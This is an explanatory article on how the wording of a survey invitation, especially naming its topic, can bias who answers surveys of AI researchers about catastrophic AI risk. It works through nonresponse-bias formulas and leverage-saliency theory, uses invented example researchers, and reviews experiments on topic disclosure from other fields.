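# How topic disclosure and invitation wording affect who answers surveys on AI risk

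## How can an invitation bias a survey of AI researchers?

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators ask published AI researchers how fast the field will advance and what the consequences will be. They ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, for which the team gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. In total, 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those with working addresses.

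One question asked respondents to suppose that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%, with 38% of respondents giving 10% or more.

The 5% figure may not represent the field, because 15,681 people with working addresses did not give a view. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be skewed if these people hold systematically different opinions. The invitation could cause such a difference if it brings AI risk to mind. A concerned researcher (here, one who thinks catastrophic risk from AI deserves serious weight) may be glad that someone is asking. A dismissive researcher, who thinks it does not, may expect 15 minutes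 of questions about science fiction and delete the email. The published figure would then be too high. The opposite effect is about as easy to imagine. Dismissive researchers who are tired of alarming headlines may answer so that their view is counted, while concerned researchers are busy with other work, which would make the figure too low. Both effects may occur in different people and partly cancel.

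### Where the missing answers go missing

Survey methodologists distinguish between unit nonresponse, item nonresponse and break-off. In unit nonresponse, an invited person answers nothing. In item nonresponse, a respondent skips a particular question, and in a break-off, a person starts the survey but leaves before the end. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) points out that skipped questions can distort a result, just as missing respondents can.

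Nearly all the nonresponse in the 2023 ESPAI came from people who never took the survey (unit nonresponse). Only 128 of the 2,778 respondents left before the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The software did not let anyone skip the question about long-run outcomes, and 2,704 people answered it. Any distortion in the 5% must therefore have arisen almost entirely before the first question.

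Most of the self-selection must have happened before anyone saw the survey. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 closed it without answering anything. The other 15,189 never opened it, so they had only the emails and whatever they already knew about the survey to go on. Some of them probably made no decision at all. The American Association for Public Opinion Research warns in its rulebook for counting responses, *Standard Definitions* (2023), that spam filters and full inboxes can keep a delivered message from being seen. Under the same rules, a person whose email bounced may or may not have been eligible, because an outdated address does not show that its owner has left the field. Including the 1,607 bounced or failed addresses lowers the response rate from 15% to just under 14%.

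### When silence changes the result

Nonresponse bias is the difference between a survey's result and the result it would have had if everyone invited had answered. A low response rate does not by itself create this bias. Statisticians analyze it by assigning each invited person a response propensity, the probability that the person answers the survey. Nobody can observe this probability directly, because each person either answers or does not, but it can be thought of as the share of times a researcher would reply if sent the same invitation in many different weeks.

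The standard formula for the bias of a mean is then

bias ≈ Cov(p, y) / p̄

Here p is a person's response propensity, y is the answer that person gives or would have given, and p̄ is the average propensity of everyone invited, which in practice is close to the response rate. Cov(p, y), the covariance of p and y, is each person's propensity minus the average propensity, multiplied by their answer minus the average answer, averaged over everyone invited. If people who are more likely to respond tend to give higher answers, the covariance is positive and the survey overstates the mean. If they tend to give lower answers, it is negative and the survey understates the mean. If propensity and answer are unrelated, it is zero.

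A short calculation gives the formula. A person with propensity p adds, on average, p × y to the sum of the answers and p to the number of respondents. The respondents' mean is therefore about the sum of all the p × y divided by the sum of all the p. This is approximate because both sums vary by chance from one survey to the next. Subtracting the true mean leaves the covariance divided by p̄, so the same covariance produces four times as much bias when 15% of people answer as when 60% do. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) credits the underlying result to the statistician Jelke Bethlehem, who published it in 1988.

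An older version assumes that each person either always responds or never does. The bias is then the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between the two groups' means. Groves and Couper (2002), in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, illustrate this with spending on clothes. Respondents report spending an average of $201 a quarter. If nonrespondents average $501, the survey's mean is $15 too low when 95% of people respond and $120 too low when 60% do. If nonrespondents average $228, the mean is only $10.80 too low at a 60% response rate.

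In a hypothetical example, a survey invites 1,000 AI researchers. Of these, 400 are concerned and would each put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 16%, while the other 600 are dismissive and would each put it at 1%. If everyone answered, the mean estimate would be 7%.

| Share of each group that answers | Concerned respondents | Dismissive respondents | Mean | Bias of the mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
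| 15% of both | 60 | 90 | 7% | 0 | 1% |
| 2% of both | 8 | 12 | 7% | 0 | 1% |
| 22.5% of concerned, 10% of dismissive | 90 | 60 | 10% | +3 points | 16% |
| 7.5% of concerned, 20% of dismissive | 30 | 120 | 4% | −3 points | 1% |

When all groups respond at the same rate, the survey is unbiased even if only 20 people in 1,000 reply, although random error is larger in a small sample. When the rates differ, the mean shifts by three points, even though the overall response rate in both biased cases is 15%, the same as in the first unbiased case.

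The formula gives the same three points. In the third row, a concerned researcher's propensity is 0.075 above the average of 0.15 and their answer is 9 points above the average of 7%, so the product is 0.675. A dismissive researcher is 0.05 below average in propensity and 6 points below in answer, so the product is 0.30. Averaged over the 400 concerned and 600 dismissive researchers, the covariance is 0.45, and dividing it by 0.15 gives 3. Groves and Couper's version gives the same result. The nonrespondents' mean would be about 6.5%, and multiplying the gap between that and the respondents' 10% by the nonresponse rate of 85% gives 3 points.

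The last column matters because the best-known ESPAI figure is a median. In the example, the median rises from 1% to 16% when concerned researchers are overrepresented but does not change when dismissive ones are. Real opinions are spread out, so a real median would not jump like that, but it can still shift by more or less than the mean. If y is 1 for anyone whose answer is above 5% and 0 for everyone else, the formula gives the bias in the share of people above 5%. The median crosses 5% when this bias moves that share across 50%.

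### Where the link between opinion and response comes from

The covariance measures the link between answering and opinion, but not its cause. The National Research Council discusses a 2008 compilation of 59 nonresponse studies by Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, who distinguish three causal patterns. Whether researchers can correct the bias afterwards depends on which pattern applies.

Nonresponse is harmless when people's reasons for ignoring a survey are unrelated to their views. For example, a researcher might ignore the email because a paper is due on Friday, which has nothing to do with their views on extinction. The covariance between responding and those views is then zero, and the missing answers would have looked much like the ones that came in.

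In the second pattern, a common cause affects both whether people respond and what they answer. The National Research Council describes a 2005 American survey of adult education that women were more likely to answer than men, which created a potential bias. The analysts dealt with it by weighting the answers so that each sex counted in proportion to its share of the population. Weighting works when the analyst knows how the common cause is distributed across the whole population. In a survey of AI researchers, the common cause could be country or seniority, which an analyst can look up.

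In the third, troublesome pattern, what the survey measures itself affects who responds. For example, people who volunteer also answer surveys at higher rates, so surveys with low response rates tend to overestimate how many people volunteer. Weighting by age or sex does not correct this, because volunteers are more likely to respond than other people of the same age and sex. Opinion about AI risk could work in the same way. If concerned researchers respond more readily than dismissive ones of the same country, seniority and employer, weighting by those characteristics will not remove the bias, and no register of researchers' opinions exists from which to build better weights.

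Statisticians call nonresponse of this kind nonignorable. It need not affect every question in a survey equally. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) estimates corrections for questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and finds them substantial for a few attitude questions and negligible for most. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because the method infers people's willingness to respond from how respondents rated the interview, which is an indirect measure. But the formula also implies that bias can differ between questions, since each question has its own y and so its own covariance. The ESPAI's forecasts of when a robot will fold laundry could be nearly free of bias even if its figure for extinction is substantially biased.

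### What in an invitation could create the link

Researchers' opinions about AI risk can affect whether they respond to a survey only if they connect the survey with that subject. If the invitation announces a survey on catastrophic risk, a researcher's view about extinction can become a reason to open the email or delete it. Stating the subject could therefore produce the third pattern. Leverage-saliency theory, which describes how the features of a request matter more to some people than to others, makes this idea more precise. The ESPAI's organisers had the same danger in mind when they gave the subject only as the future of AI progress.

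Even a vague invitation of that sort, which names a broad subject and does not mention risk, can let topic interest affect who responds. Topic interest is how much a person cares about the subject, whatever their opinion on it. Someone who enjoys arguing about the future of AI is more likely to open the survey than someone who only wants to get a model to train. If people with that interest also tend to give higher or lower chances of disaster, topic interest is a common cause of responding and of the estimates given. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* lists interest in the survey topic as a variable that can reduce the covariance when adjusted for. However, a questionnaire can measure interest only among the people who fill it in.

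The length announced in an invitation can also select for people interested in the subject, who will presumably accept a longer survey. The 2023 ESPAI took a median of about 16 minutes by its organisers' estimate, and they offered $50 or an equivalent reward partly to attract people who would not have taken it for the subject alone. A long survey might also lose people with no firm opinion while keeping both the strongly concerned and the strongly dismissive. The mean could then stay about right, but the answers would look more polarised than the field is.

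An invitation can also bias a survey by identifying its sponsor. The names and institutions in an email can reveal a subject that the wording leaves out, at least to recipients who know the organisers' earlier work. Whether or not they reveal the subject, they can affect who responds, because people trust some institutions and distrust others, and a researcher's trust in an institution may be correlated with their view of AI risk.

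All of these features can also change the answers of people who would have taken part anyway, which is a measurement effect. A researcher who opens a survey billed as about AI catastrophe may already have catastrophe in mind at the first question and give a higher number than they otherwise would. The covariance formula does not capture this effect because it treats each person's answer as fixed. A reader who saw only the published median could not distinguish it from the effect of a change in who answers.

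## What does leverage-saliency theory predict about who answers?

Survey organisations have long known that some changes to a request, such as offering money, raise response rates on average. In *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*, Groves, Singer and Corning (2000) tried to explain why the same change works on some people but not others.

Leverage-saliency theory treats a survey request as a set of attributes, such as the topic, the length, the payment and the organisation behind it. An attribute's leverage is how strongly, and in which direction, it would affect a given person's decision to take part. Leverage varies from person to person. A payment may matter a great deal to a student and hardly at all to a professor, and a topic that attracts one researcher may repel another.

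An attribute of a survey affects a person's decision to respond only if they notice it. The attribute's salience is how prominent the request makes it. For example, a researcher's intense concern about extinction risk will not make them open an email that gives no hint of the subject.

### The scale and the sum

Groves, Singer and Corning picture the decision to answer a survey as a weighing scale. Each attribute of the survey is a weight, placed on one side of the pivot if it attracts the person and on the other if it puts them off. Its distance from the pivot is its leverage, meaning how much the person cares about it, and its heaviness is its salience, meaning how much the request emphasizes it. A passing mention of something a person cares about deeply can therefore outweigh a long paragraph about something that barely matters to them.

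The turning force of a weight on a beam is its distance from the pivot times its heaviness, so the picture suggests a formula. The theory itself is verbal, and this is only one way to render it. A person takes part if

L₁S₁ + L₂S₂ + L₃S₃ + … > T

L₁ is the leverage of the first attribute for that person, which can be positive or negative, and S₁ is its salience, which is zero if the request does not mention it. The other terms are defined the same way for the other attributes. The threshold T is how much persuasion the person needs before giving time to a stranger, and it varies from week to week with their workload. The person's response propensity is the share of weeks in which the sum exceeds T.

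Groves and Couper argue that most people decide about surveys quickly and by rule of thumb rather than by such a calculation, since refusals tend to come early in the conversation and people rarely ask for more information. A researcher skimming an inbox may notice only two or three attributes of the request. But Groves and Couper expect people to weigh a request more carefully when the topic matters to them.

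Leverage-saliency theory was developed for interviewers, who can adapt the request to each person. Some interviewers reported driving the family's older car to poor neighbourhoods, and an experienced interviewer who sees one appeal fail will try another. In the theory's terms, the interviewer makes different features of the survey salient to different households. The wording of a mass email is fixed in advance and is the same for every recipient, so it will suit some researchers better than others.

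### Cash, civic duty and a logo

Groves, Singer and Corning illustrated the theory by comparing how cash affected people with different levels of community involvement. People who are active in their community may already feel some obligation to answer a survey, so money should make less difference to them. *Paying Respondents for Survey Participation* (Singer and Kulka, 2002) reports that, in their study, cash raised the response rate significantly more among people who scored low on a measure of community involvement than among those who scored high, who tended to take part anyway. A survey without payment would therefore have made the population look more involved than it was.

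Groves, Singer and Corning call their indicators of leverage and salience weak. They still found the pattern, which is somewhat encouraging because noisy measures usually make a real effect harder to detect. But community involvement is only a proxy for the leverage of civic duty, and active people may also differ from others in income or age, which could change how much cash matters to them. The illustration also covers only payment and civic duty, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that a stated topic works the same way.

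Singer and Kulka also describe an experiment with American exit polls that is closer to the problem of biased invitations. In a random sample of precincts, interviewers carried clipboards and folders that clearly linked them to the major media, and they handed out pens with the same logo. More voters answered, but the poll became less accurate because the change brought in a disproportionate number of Democrats. The theory explains this if the logos made media sponsorship more salient and that sponsorship had more positive leverage for Democrats than for Republicans.

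### From leverage to bias

Combining the theory with the covariance formula for nonresponse bias gives its predictions for a survey's result. Suppose that each extra point in a person's sum raises their response propensity by the same amount, b, and that everyone receives the same wording. Suppose also that people's thresholds are unrelated to their answers. Then

bias ≈ (b / p̄) × [S₁ × Cov(L₁, y) + S₂ × Cov(L₂, y) + …]

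As before, y is a person's answer and p̄ is the average propensity. Saliences are the same for everyone, so each attribute contributes its salience multiplied by the covariance between its leverage and y. The straight-line assumption fails for people who are almost certain to respond or almost certain not to, but it is reasonable for everyone else.

Groves, Singer and Corning warn of serious nonresponse error when people differ both in the leverage they give an attribute and in their answers to the survey's main questions. Under the formula, this error arises only if the two differences are also correlated. If long surveys put off concerned and dismissive researchers equally, announcing the length will lower the response rate without favouring either group.

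The first prediction is that mentioning a topic selects people who are interested in it, and does so more strongly as the topic becomes more prominent. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* derives this hypothesis from the theory and tests whether the resulting nonresponse is nonignorable. Whether this selection biases an estimate of extinction risk depends on how leverage and opinion are related, which the theory does not specify.

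Hiding the topic should weaken the selection. If the invitation gives no hint of extinction risk, the topic's salience is zero and its term disappears. However, a vague invitation still has to mention some subject, and that subject's leverage may also covary with opinion. Recipients who are told less about the topic may also rely more on other things they notice, such as the sender's name.

A payment should reduce the selection bias. If it has the same leverage for everyone, its covariance with opinion is zero, so it adds nothing inside the brackets, but it raises the average propensity, which shrinks the bias. In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, the survey's mean was 10% instead of 7% because concerned researchers responded more readily. If a payment then adds 15 percentage points to everyone's propensity, 150 researchers from each group respond and the mean falls to 8.5%. This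 halves the bias, although the gap between the two groups' response rates is unchanged.

This depends on the payment appealing equally to people with different opinions. If it mainly attracts students, and students think differently about AI risk from professors, the payment introduces its own bias. Singer and Kulka caution that people recruited by payment may not resemble the rest of their group.

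The evidence on payment mostly fits the prediction, though some of it is weak. Organisers of the US National Survey of College Graduates believed the survey mattered more to scientists and engineers than to other graduates. In a pretest, the other graduates were underrepresented by 9.8 percentage points without a payment and 7.1 with one. The reduction was not statistically significant, and it disappeared after extensive follow-up. *Variation in Incentive Effects across Neighbourhoods* (2014) reports an Irish experiment that offered households either €10 or €25. The larger sum had the most effect in neighbourhoods where cooperation was otherwise low. The theory predicts this, but such neighbourhoods also have more people left to persuade, so almost any effective measure might show the same pattern.

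### Three researchers and two letters

Ana, Ben and Clara are invented AI researchers who each represent a third of the field. Ana is concerned and puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 16%. Ben is indifferent to the debate and would say 4% if pressed. Clara is dismissive and says 1%. The field's true mean is therefore 7%.

The three researchers might receive either of two letters. The risk letter invites them to a survey on whether AI could cause human extinction. It gives extinction risk a salience of 2 and AI progress a salience of 1, since the subject also involves where AI is heading. The progress letter invites them to a survey on the future of AI progress, and gives extinction risk a salience of 0 and AI progress a salience of 2. Each researcher will take part only if their sum is above 3.

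Clara appears twice in the table because a dismissive researcher may find talk of extinction tiresome and avoid it, or may be eager to put her disagreement on record.

| Researcher | Leverage of extinction risk | Leverage of AI progress | Sum for risk letter | Sum for progress letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +4 | +2 | 10 (answers) | 4 (answers) |
| Ben | 0 | +1 | 1 (ignores it) | 2 (ignores it) |
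| Clara, if she avoids the subject | −3 | +2 | −4 (ignores it) | 4 (answers) |
| Clara, if she wants to object | +3 | +2 | 8 (answers) | 4 (answers) |

If Clara avoids the subject, only Ana answers the risk letter, and the survey's mean is 16%. Both answer the progress letter, and the mean falls to 8.5%. This is the bias people usually worry about in AI risk surveys, and here the progress letter's vague wording removes most of it.

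If Clara wants to object, she and Ana answer both letters, and the mean estimate is 8.5% for each. The people with the highest and lowest estimates answer the risk letter, but Ben doesn't. The mean is only 1.5 points too high, but half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more, compared with a third of the field.

Adding a payment with a leverage of 3 for everyone and a salience of 1 raises every sum by 3. Ben, who doesn't care about the topic, now answers both letters. With the progress letter, all three respond and the mean is exactly right. With the risk letter, the payment is too small to bring in the version of Clara who dislikes the topic, so only Ana and Ben respond and the mean is 10%.

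These numbers were chosen for simplicity, and real leverages could be quite different. But the two versions of Clara show why interest in a topic must be distinguished from opinion about it. Her opinion is 1% in both cases, while the topic's leverage changes from −3 to +3. Ana and the Clara who wants to object are both very interested in extinction risk but disagree about it almost completely.

Higher response rates among interested people would therefore inflate the ESPAI's figure only if concerned researchers were more likely than dismissive ones to be interested. Such a difference seems plausible, since a person who considers a danger negligible has less reason to spend time on it. But some dismissive researchers argue energetically about AI risk, and a concerned researcher may avoid a survey because the subject is upsetting or because another survey seems pointless.

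### Two meanings of "topic salience"

Survey researchers use "topic salience" in two ways, so evidence about one can be mistaken for evidence about the other. In leverage-saliency theory, salience is how prominent the topic is in the request. Elsewhere, the phrase often means how important the topic is to the person, which is closer to what the theory calls leverage.

*Topic Salience and Propensity to Respond to Surveys* (Boyle, Berman and colleagues, 2019) uses "salience" in both senses. It explains the theory with salience as the emphasis a feature receives in the request, but then studies topic salience as importance to the respondent. Boyle and colleagues asked nearly 2,000 members of a US web panel how important it would be to take part in government surveys on various topics, and how likely they would be to do so. Of those who considered a topic very important, 47% said they definitely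 would take part, compared with 10% of those who considered it somewhat important and 5% of those who considered it not too important.

The gap is large, but it measures the intentions of people who had already joined a survey panel. Everyone also knew the topic when answering, so the study cannot show what happens when an invitation leaves the topic out. It provides evidence about topic interest but little evidence about prominence.

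The organisers of an AI survey can decide how prominently the email mentions extinction risk, but not how much Ana cares about it. Extinction risk has no salience in the progress letter, even though it is still just as important to her.

### Benefits and costs

Eleanor Singer, one of the theory's three originators, later proposed a simpler account in *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation* (2011), in which people take part when they think the benefits outweigh the costs. They may make this judgement instantly and with poor information. Benefits include payment, interest in the topic and the feeling of helping research, while costs include time, effort and loss of privacy. Singer adds that the same feature, such as the topic or the sponsor, can be a benefit to one person and a cost to another.

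This puts the positive terms of the earlier formula on one side and the negative terms on the other. Under both theories, a risk letter can attract Ana and repel Clara. The theories differ mainly in emphasis. Singer observes that efforts based on leverage-saliency theory have mostly tried to overcome people's objections, whereas the emphasis in benefit-cost theory is on giving them a reason to take part. Under benefit-cost theory, shortening the survey may do little to persuade Ben, because he has no strong objection to it and sees no benefit in answering.

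Singer's evidence comes largely from asking people about hypothetical surveys. In 2003, interviewers described two real surveys to 519 people and asked how willing they would be to participate. People were more willing if they expected personal or social benefits, and less willing if they saw greater risks. In later web experiments, perceived benefits explained far more of the variation in willingness than perceived risk or harm did. But the people in the 2003 study had already agreed to one interview, so they are a poor guide to people who ignore every request. Singer also acknowledges that no experiment had yet shown that people take part only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

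Adding up the separate effects of a survey's attributes does not explain the results of some experiments in Singer's review. In one set, students considered an innocuous survey of student life. Those given an elaborate promise of confidentiality, along with a copy of the German data protection law, were less willing to take part than those given a brief promise or none. In one of these experiments, those given the elaborate promise also expected more threatening questions. Across 64 experiments, however, strong assurances improved response in more than 70% of the experiments on sensitive topics, compared with about a third of those on nonsensitive topics.

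The leverage of a confidentiality promise therefore seems to depend on the survey's topic, and a better formula would need extra terms for such combinations. In an AI survey, a vague subject followed by several paragraphs of assurances might similarly lead a researcher to suspect that the questions are more controversial than the invitation suggests.

### Can the theory be wrong?

A critic could object that leverage-saliency theory fits any result. If an invitation that mentions AI risk attracts researchers who dismiss that risk, the topic must have had positive leverage for them. If it deters them, the leverage must have been negative, and if nothing changes, the positive and negative leverages must have cancelled out. The formula contains several unknown quantities for each person, but we observe only whether that person responded. Benefit-cost theory has the same weakness if the only evidence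 that the benefits outweighed the costs is that the person took part.

The objection holds when researchers infer leverage from the same response they use it to explain. The account of the exit poll above has this problem because it included no earlier measure of how Democrats and Republicans felt about media sponsorship. The objection is weaker when researchers have a separate indicator of leverage. In the example of cash and civic duty, the theory implied that money would matter less to people who were more involved in their community, and the data could have shown the opposite.

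For topics, a good test would first measure people's interests and then randomly vary how prominent the topic is. Boyle and colleagues recount that Robert Groves and his collaborators considered an ideal version of this test in 2004 and concluded that it was practically impossible, because two requests to the same person can't be independent, interests are difficult to measure directly, and it is impractical to write an introduction in which only the topic stands out. Groves and his collaborators instead compared different people and used indirect signs of interest.

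Even with that compromise, the theory can still be shown to be wrong. If people with an established interest in a subject were no more likely to respond when the invitation featured it, that would be evidence against the prediction about topics. A defender could reply that recipients had overlooked the subject, but researchers can check this by asking a sample of them what they remember of the invitation.

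With AI researchers, the theory gives no independent reason to expect Clara to avoid the topic rather than object to it. Using the theory to predict the direction of the ESPAI's bias first requires evidence, other than their response to the survey, of which reaction is more common among dismissive researchers.

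## What happens when researchers vary the stated topic of a survey?

Experiments in other populations give some evidence on whether people who dismiss a problem avoid surveys about it or seek them out. Researchers send people nearly the same questionnaire but randomly vary the topic they announce in the invitation. Any difference in how many people respond, or in who responds, is then due to either the invitation or chance.

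A difference in the answers is harder to interpret because the stated topic may have changed who responded (self-selection) or how people answered (a measurement effect). Researchers can separate these explanations more easily if they already have information about the people they invite.

### Birds and shopping malls

In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004), Groves, Presser and Dipko chose people with known connections to a subject. They sampled five populations, used surveys on five topics and compared two incentive conditions. According to *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, 2009), the topic had a large effect on response rates in three of the populations but not in a fourth, donors to fringe political candidates. These donors presumably cared about politics more than most people do,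 so even a strong interest in a subject does not guarantee that someone will answer a survey about it.

In 2006, Groves and a larger team reported several attempts to create nonresponse bias on purpose. In one, they mailed a survey to members of the American Birding Association, donors to the World Wildlife Fund and the general public. Some people received a questionnaire titled "Birds, Bird-Watching, and Birding", with a large picture of a bird on the cover, and others received one supposedly about the design of indoor shopping malls. Members of the birding association answered the bird version at a much higher rate than the other two groups.

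The wildlife donors are more informative because only some of them watch birds. Among the donors who replied, those who received the bird version were much more likely to report that they had watched birds in the past year. An estimate of how many donors watch birds would therefore have depended heavily on the title. Tourangeau and colleagues attribute the difference to self-selection, though they think the questionnaire probably also reminded people of times they had watched birds.

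In mailings that included $2, the stated topic made less difference to reported bird-watching, as leverage-saliency theory would predict. This is also a reason to doubt that memory fully explains the topic's effect, since a picture of a bird should remind people of their bird-watching equally well with or without the money.

But few people object to birds, so the experiment cannot show how Clara, the invented dismissive researcher, would react to a letter about extinction. The bias was also hard to produce. In the 2006 work, Groves and his team tried three times to influence response rates, and only the birding experiment succeeded.

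### Postcards about COVID-19

A Canadian experiment from the start of the pandemic comes closest to the problem of AI surveys, because it also concerned a danger whose seriousness people disputed. Kennedy, Charifson and colleagues (2022, *Prospective sampling bias in COVID-19 recruitment methods*) mailed postcards to about 155,000 randomly selected households across Canada, beginning on 23 March 2020. On two-thirds of the postcards they asked for people's views on COVID-19, and on the rest for views on "healthcare in Canada". The postcards differed only in their wording and picture. All of them led to the same online survey, had the same university and funder logos, and offered entry into a draw for $200 prizes.

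The uneven split was a compromise within the research team. Mentioning COVID-19 seemed very likely to raise the response rate, and some members doubted that it would bias the sample, since people of all political views seemed interested in the virus in March 2020.

The COVID-19 postcard brought 1,730 responses from 104,676 households, a rate of 1.65%. The health postcard brought 243 from 50,082, or 0.49%. Naming the virus and changing the picture together made a response about 3.4 times as likely.

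It also brought in people who were more worried. Kennedy and colleagues asked respondents to rate their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale. They compared the two groups after adjusting for age, gender, region and week of response.

They report the differences as odds ratios. The odds of agreeing are the number of people who agree divided by the number who do not, so they are 1 if 50 people in 100 agree and 1.5 if 60 do. The odds ratio here is the health group's odds divided by the COVID-19 group's, so a ratio below 1 means that the health group agreed less. The statistical model assumes that this ratio is the same wherever the five-point scale is split in two, for instance between "neutral" and "agree" or between "agree" and "strongly agree".

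| Statement | Odds ratio, health group to COVID-19 group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Getting sick with COVID-19 can be serious | 0.71 | 0.52 to 0.98 |
| I will probably get COVID-19 | 0.74 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| The federal government exaggerates the threat | 1.44 | 1.07 to 1.94 |
| COVID-19 will not affect many Canadians | 1.21 | 0.92 to 1.60 |

All four ratios point towards greater concern in the COVID-19 group. The last is not statistically significant because its interval includes 1. The other three intervals come close to 1, so the true effects could be quite small. The result for exaggeration also depends somewhat on the adjustments, since a simpler test without them gave a p-value of 0.09.

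Odds ratios can make a difference look larger than it is. Inverting the first ratio shows that the COVID-19 group's odds of agreeing that the illness can be serious were 1.4 times the health group's. If 50% of the health group had agreed, that would mean 58% of the COVID-19 group did, and if 90% had agreed, it would mean 93%. The wording had a large effect on how many people answered and a moderate effect on what the respondents as a whole believed.

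These two results also suggest that the COVID-19 postcard drew more responses from people who thought the threat exaggerated, perhaps because they wanted to object, though it had a stronger effect on people who accepted the threat. If self-selection explains the whole difference in opinion, the postcard multiplied response among those who accepted the threat by 1.44 times as much as among the doubters. Since response rose by a factor of 3.4 overall, it must have at least doubled among the doubters.

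That conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic because the postcards also had different pictures. The COVID-19 postcard showed the virus, while the health postcard showed what Kennedy and colleagues call a drab operating theatre. If the better picture accounts for much of the rise in response, the wording may have attracted few doubters, or may even have put some off.

The difference in opinion might not be entirely due to self-selection either. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the postcard may have made people think about the virus before they reached the questions, or that respondents may have guessed that the researchers were worried and answered accordingly. The experiment cannot rule out these measurement effects because nobody had recorded the households' opinions beforehand. But the health group was also about four years older on average, which measurement effects cannot explain.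 The two versions did attract somewhat different people, which makes it more plausible that they attracted people with different opinions too.

Kennedy and colleagues recommend that researchers consider more generic wording or correct for the skew in their analysis. They acknowledge that health is not a neutral survey topic, and more than 99% of households ignored the health postcard too. The two samples differed, but without an independent measure of Canadian opinion, there is no way to tell which was closer to the truth.

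### Voters who answer surveys about voting

Surveys that ask people whether they voted can be checked against official vote counts. The share of respondents who say they voted is usually well above actual turnout. One possible reason is that people who don't vote also don't want to answer questions about politics.

In *Survey recruitment messages and reported turnout*, McGregor, Pruysers and colleagues (2022) told three groups of people in Ontario that a survey was about politics and gave a fourth group no indication of its subject. Nearly 5,000 people responded. The completion rate was about the same whether or not people were told the subject, but a smaller share of respondents in the fourth group said they had voted. McGregor and colleagues suggest that mentioning politics attracted voters and put off non-voters.

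An organiser who checks only the completion rate can miss a change in who answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a political invitation brings in 80 voters and 20 non-voters, while an invitation that names no subject brings in 74 voters and 26 non-voters. Both produce 100 responses, but reported turnout falls from 80% to 74%.

Disclosing the topic may also have affected people's answers, since those who know that a survey is about politics may be more inclined to claim that they voted. However, everyone was answering a political survey, so the fourth group would have discovered its subject once they began. That should have reduced any difference in how honestly the groups reported voting, though it might not have removed it.

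The Ontario experiment provides the most direct support for keeping an invitation vague, but it concerns political engagement more than political opinion. Voters and non-voters differ in how much they care about elections, while conservative and liberal voters could react to the invitation in the same way. The organisers also withheld the subject altogether, whereas even a vague invitation names one.

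The American National Election Studies (ANES) has a recruitment problem that involves opinion more directly, because Trump voters are among the people it struggles to recruit. In a test of recruitment messages on an opt-in web panel, ANES (2023) asked people how they had voted and then showed each of them one of 12 descriptions of a future study. Some descriptions gave its subject as "life in the United States today", and others mentioned current issues and public affairs. Because the vote question came first, researchers can compare how the wording affects Trump and Biden voters. But the more political descriptions also mentioned the study's 70-year history and its importance to democracy, so researchers cannot attribute a difference between the versions to the subject alone.

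### Guns, crime and a web panel

Tourangeau and colleagues did the most to separate self-selection from measurement effects, by surveying the same people twice. In January 2007, they invited 47,078 members of two American web panels to a University of Michigan survey on "attitudes and lifestyles". Panel members sign up to receive survey invitations and get points or entries into prize games for completing surveys. The first 3,000 people to complete the survey gave their views on gun control, rated the importance of ten issues, and rated 12 organisations, three of which the researchers had made up.

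A month later, the team invited all 3,000 to what looked like an unrelated survey. Each invitation gave a randomly chosen topic, sponsor and length, but everyone who accepted received the same questions. The sponsors were the three invented organisations, two of which sounded as if they were on opposite sides of the gun debate.

| Feature of the invitation | Version | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
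| Topic | Crime prevention | 67.8% |
| Topic | Gun control policies | 67.0% |
| Sponsor | National Center for the Study of Crime | 68.0% |
| Sponsor | National Coalition of Gun Owners | 66.0% |
| Sponsor | National Coalition for Victims of Gun Violence | 68.2% |
| Length | 5 minutes | 69.9% |
| Length | Not mentioned | 67.6% |
| Length | 20 minutes | 65.4% |

The gap between 5 and 20 minutes was statistically significant. The differences between topics and between sponsors were not.

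Tourangeau and colleagues had expected topic and sponsor to have little effect on the overall response rate, because they thought opposite reactions would cancel out. Mentioning gun control, for example, would make people who cared about it more likely to respond and people who did not care less likely. But people who had rated the announced topic as important in the earlier survey were no more likely to respond than people who had not, whichever topic they received. Those who liked the announced sponsor were not significantly more likely to respond either.

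People's survey habits mattered much more than the stated topic. Those who belonged to five or more panels were considerably more likely to respond, and those who had refused many recent invitations were less likely. The odds of responding were 1.7 times as high in one panel as in the other, perhaps because the first panel guaranteed a reward for each survey while the second offered chances to win prizes.

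The wording did not noticeably change the mix of opinions among respondents. Among people invited to the gun control survey, 59% of respondents and 61% of nonrespondents had favoured gun control over gun rights in the first survey. Among those invited to the crime survey, 61% of both groups had. Mentioning gun control also did not seem to attract people with more extreme views, as the team had thought it might. If anything, the crime survey lost political moderates, who made up 41% of its respondents and 48% of its nonrespondents.

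One result is only weak evidence that a partisan sponsor puts off moderates. When the invitation named the gun owners' coalition, 42% of respondents were moderates, compared with 52% of nonrespondents, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education and race. But the percentages were the same among people who expected a five-minute survey, and there is no obvious reason why a short survey would repel moderates. Only four of the team's many comparisons were still significant after adjustment, and the team would have expected about 2.7 by chance.

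The invitation had little effect on who answered, but it did affect some of the answers. People expressed more support for gun control when the announced topic was crime prevention than when it was gun control. Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that thinking about crime brings arguments for gun control to mind. The difference was very small, about 0.07 of a standard deviation, and an organiser could easily have predicted the opposite effect.

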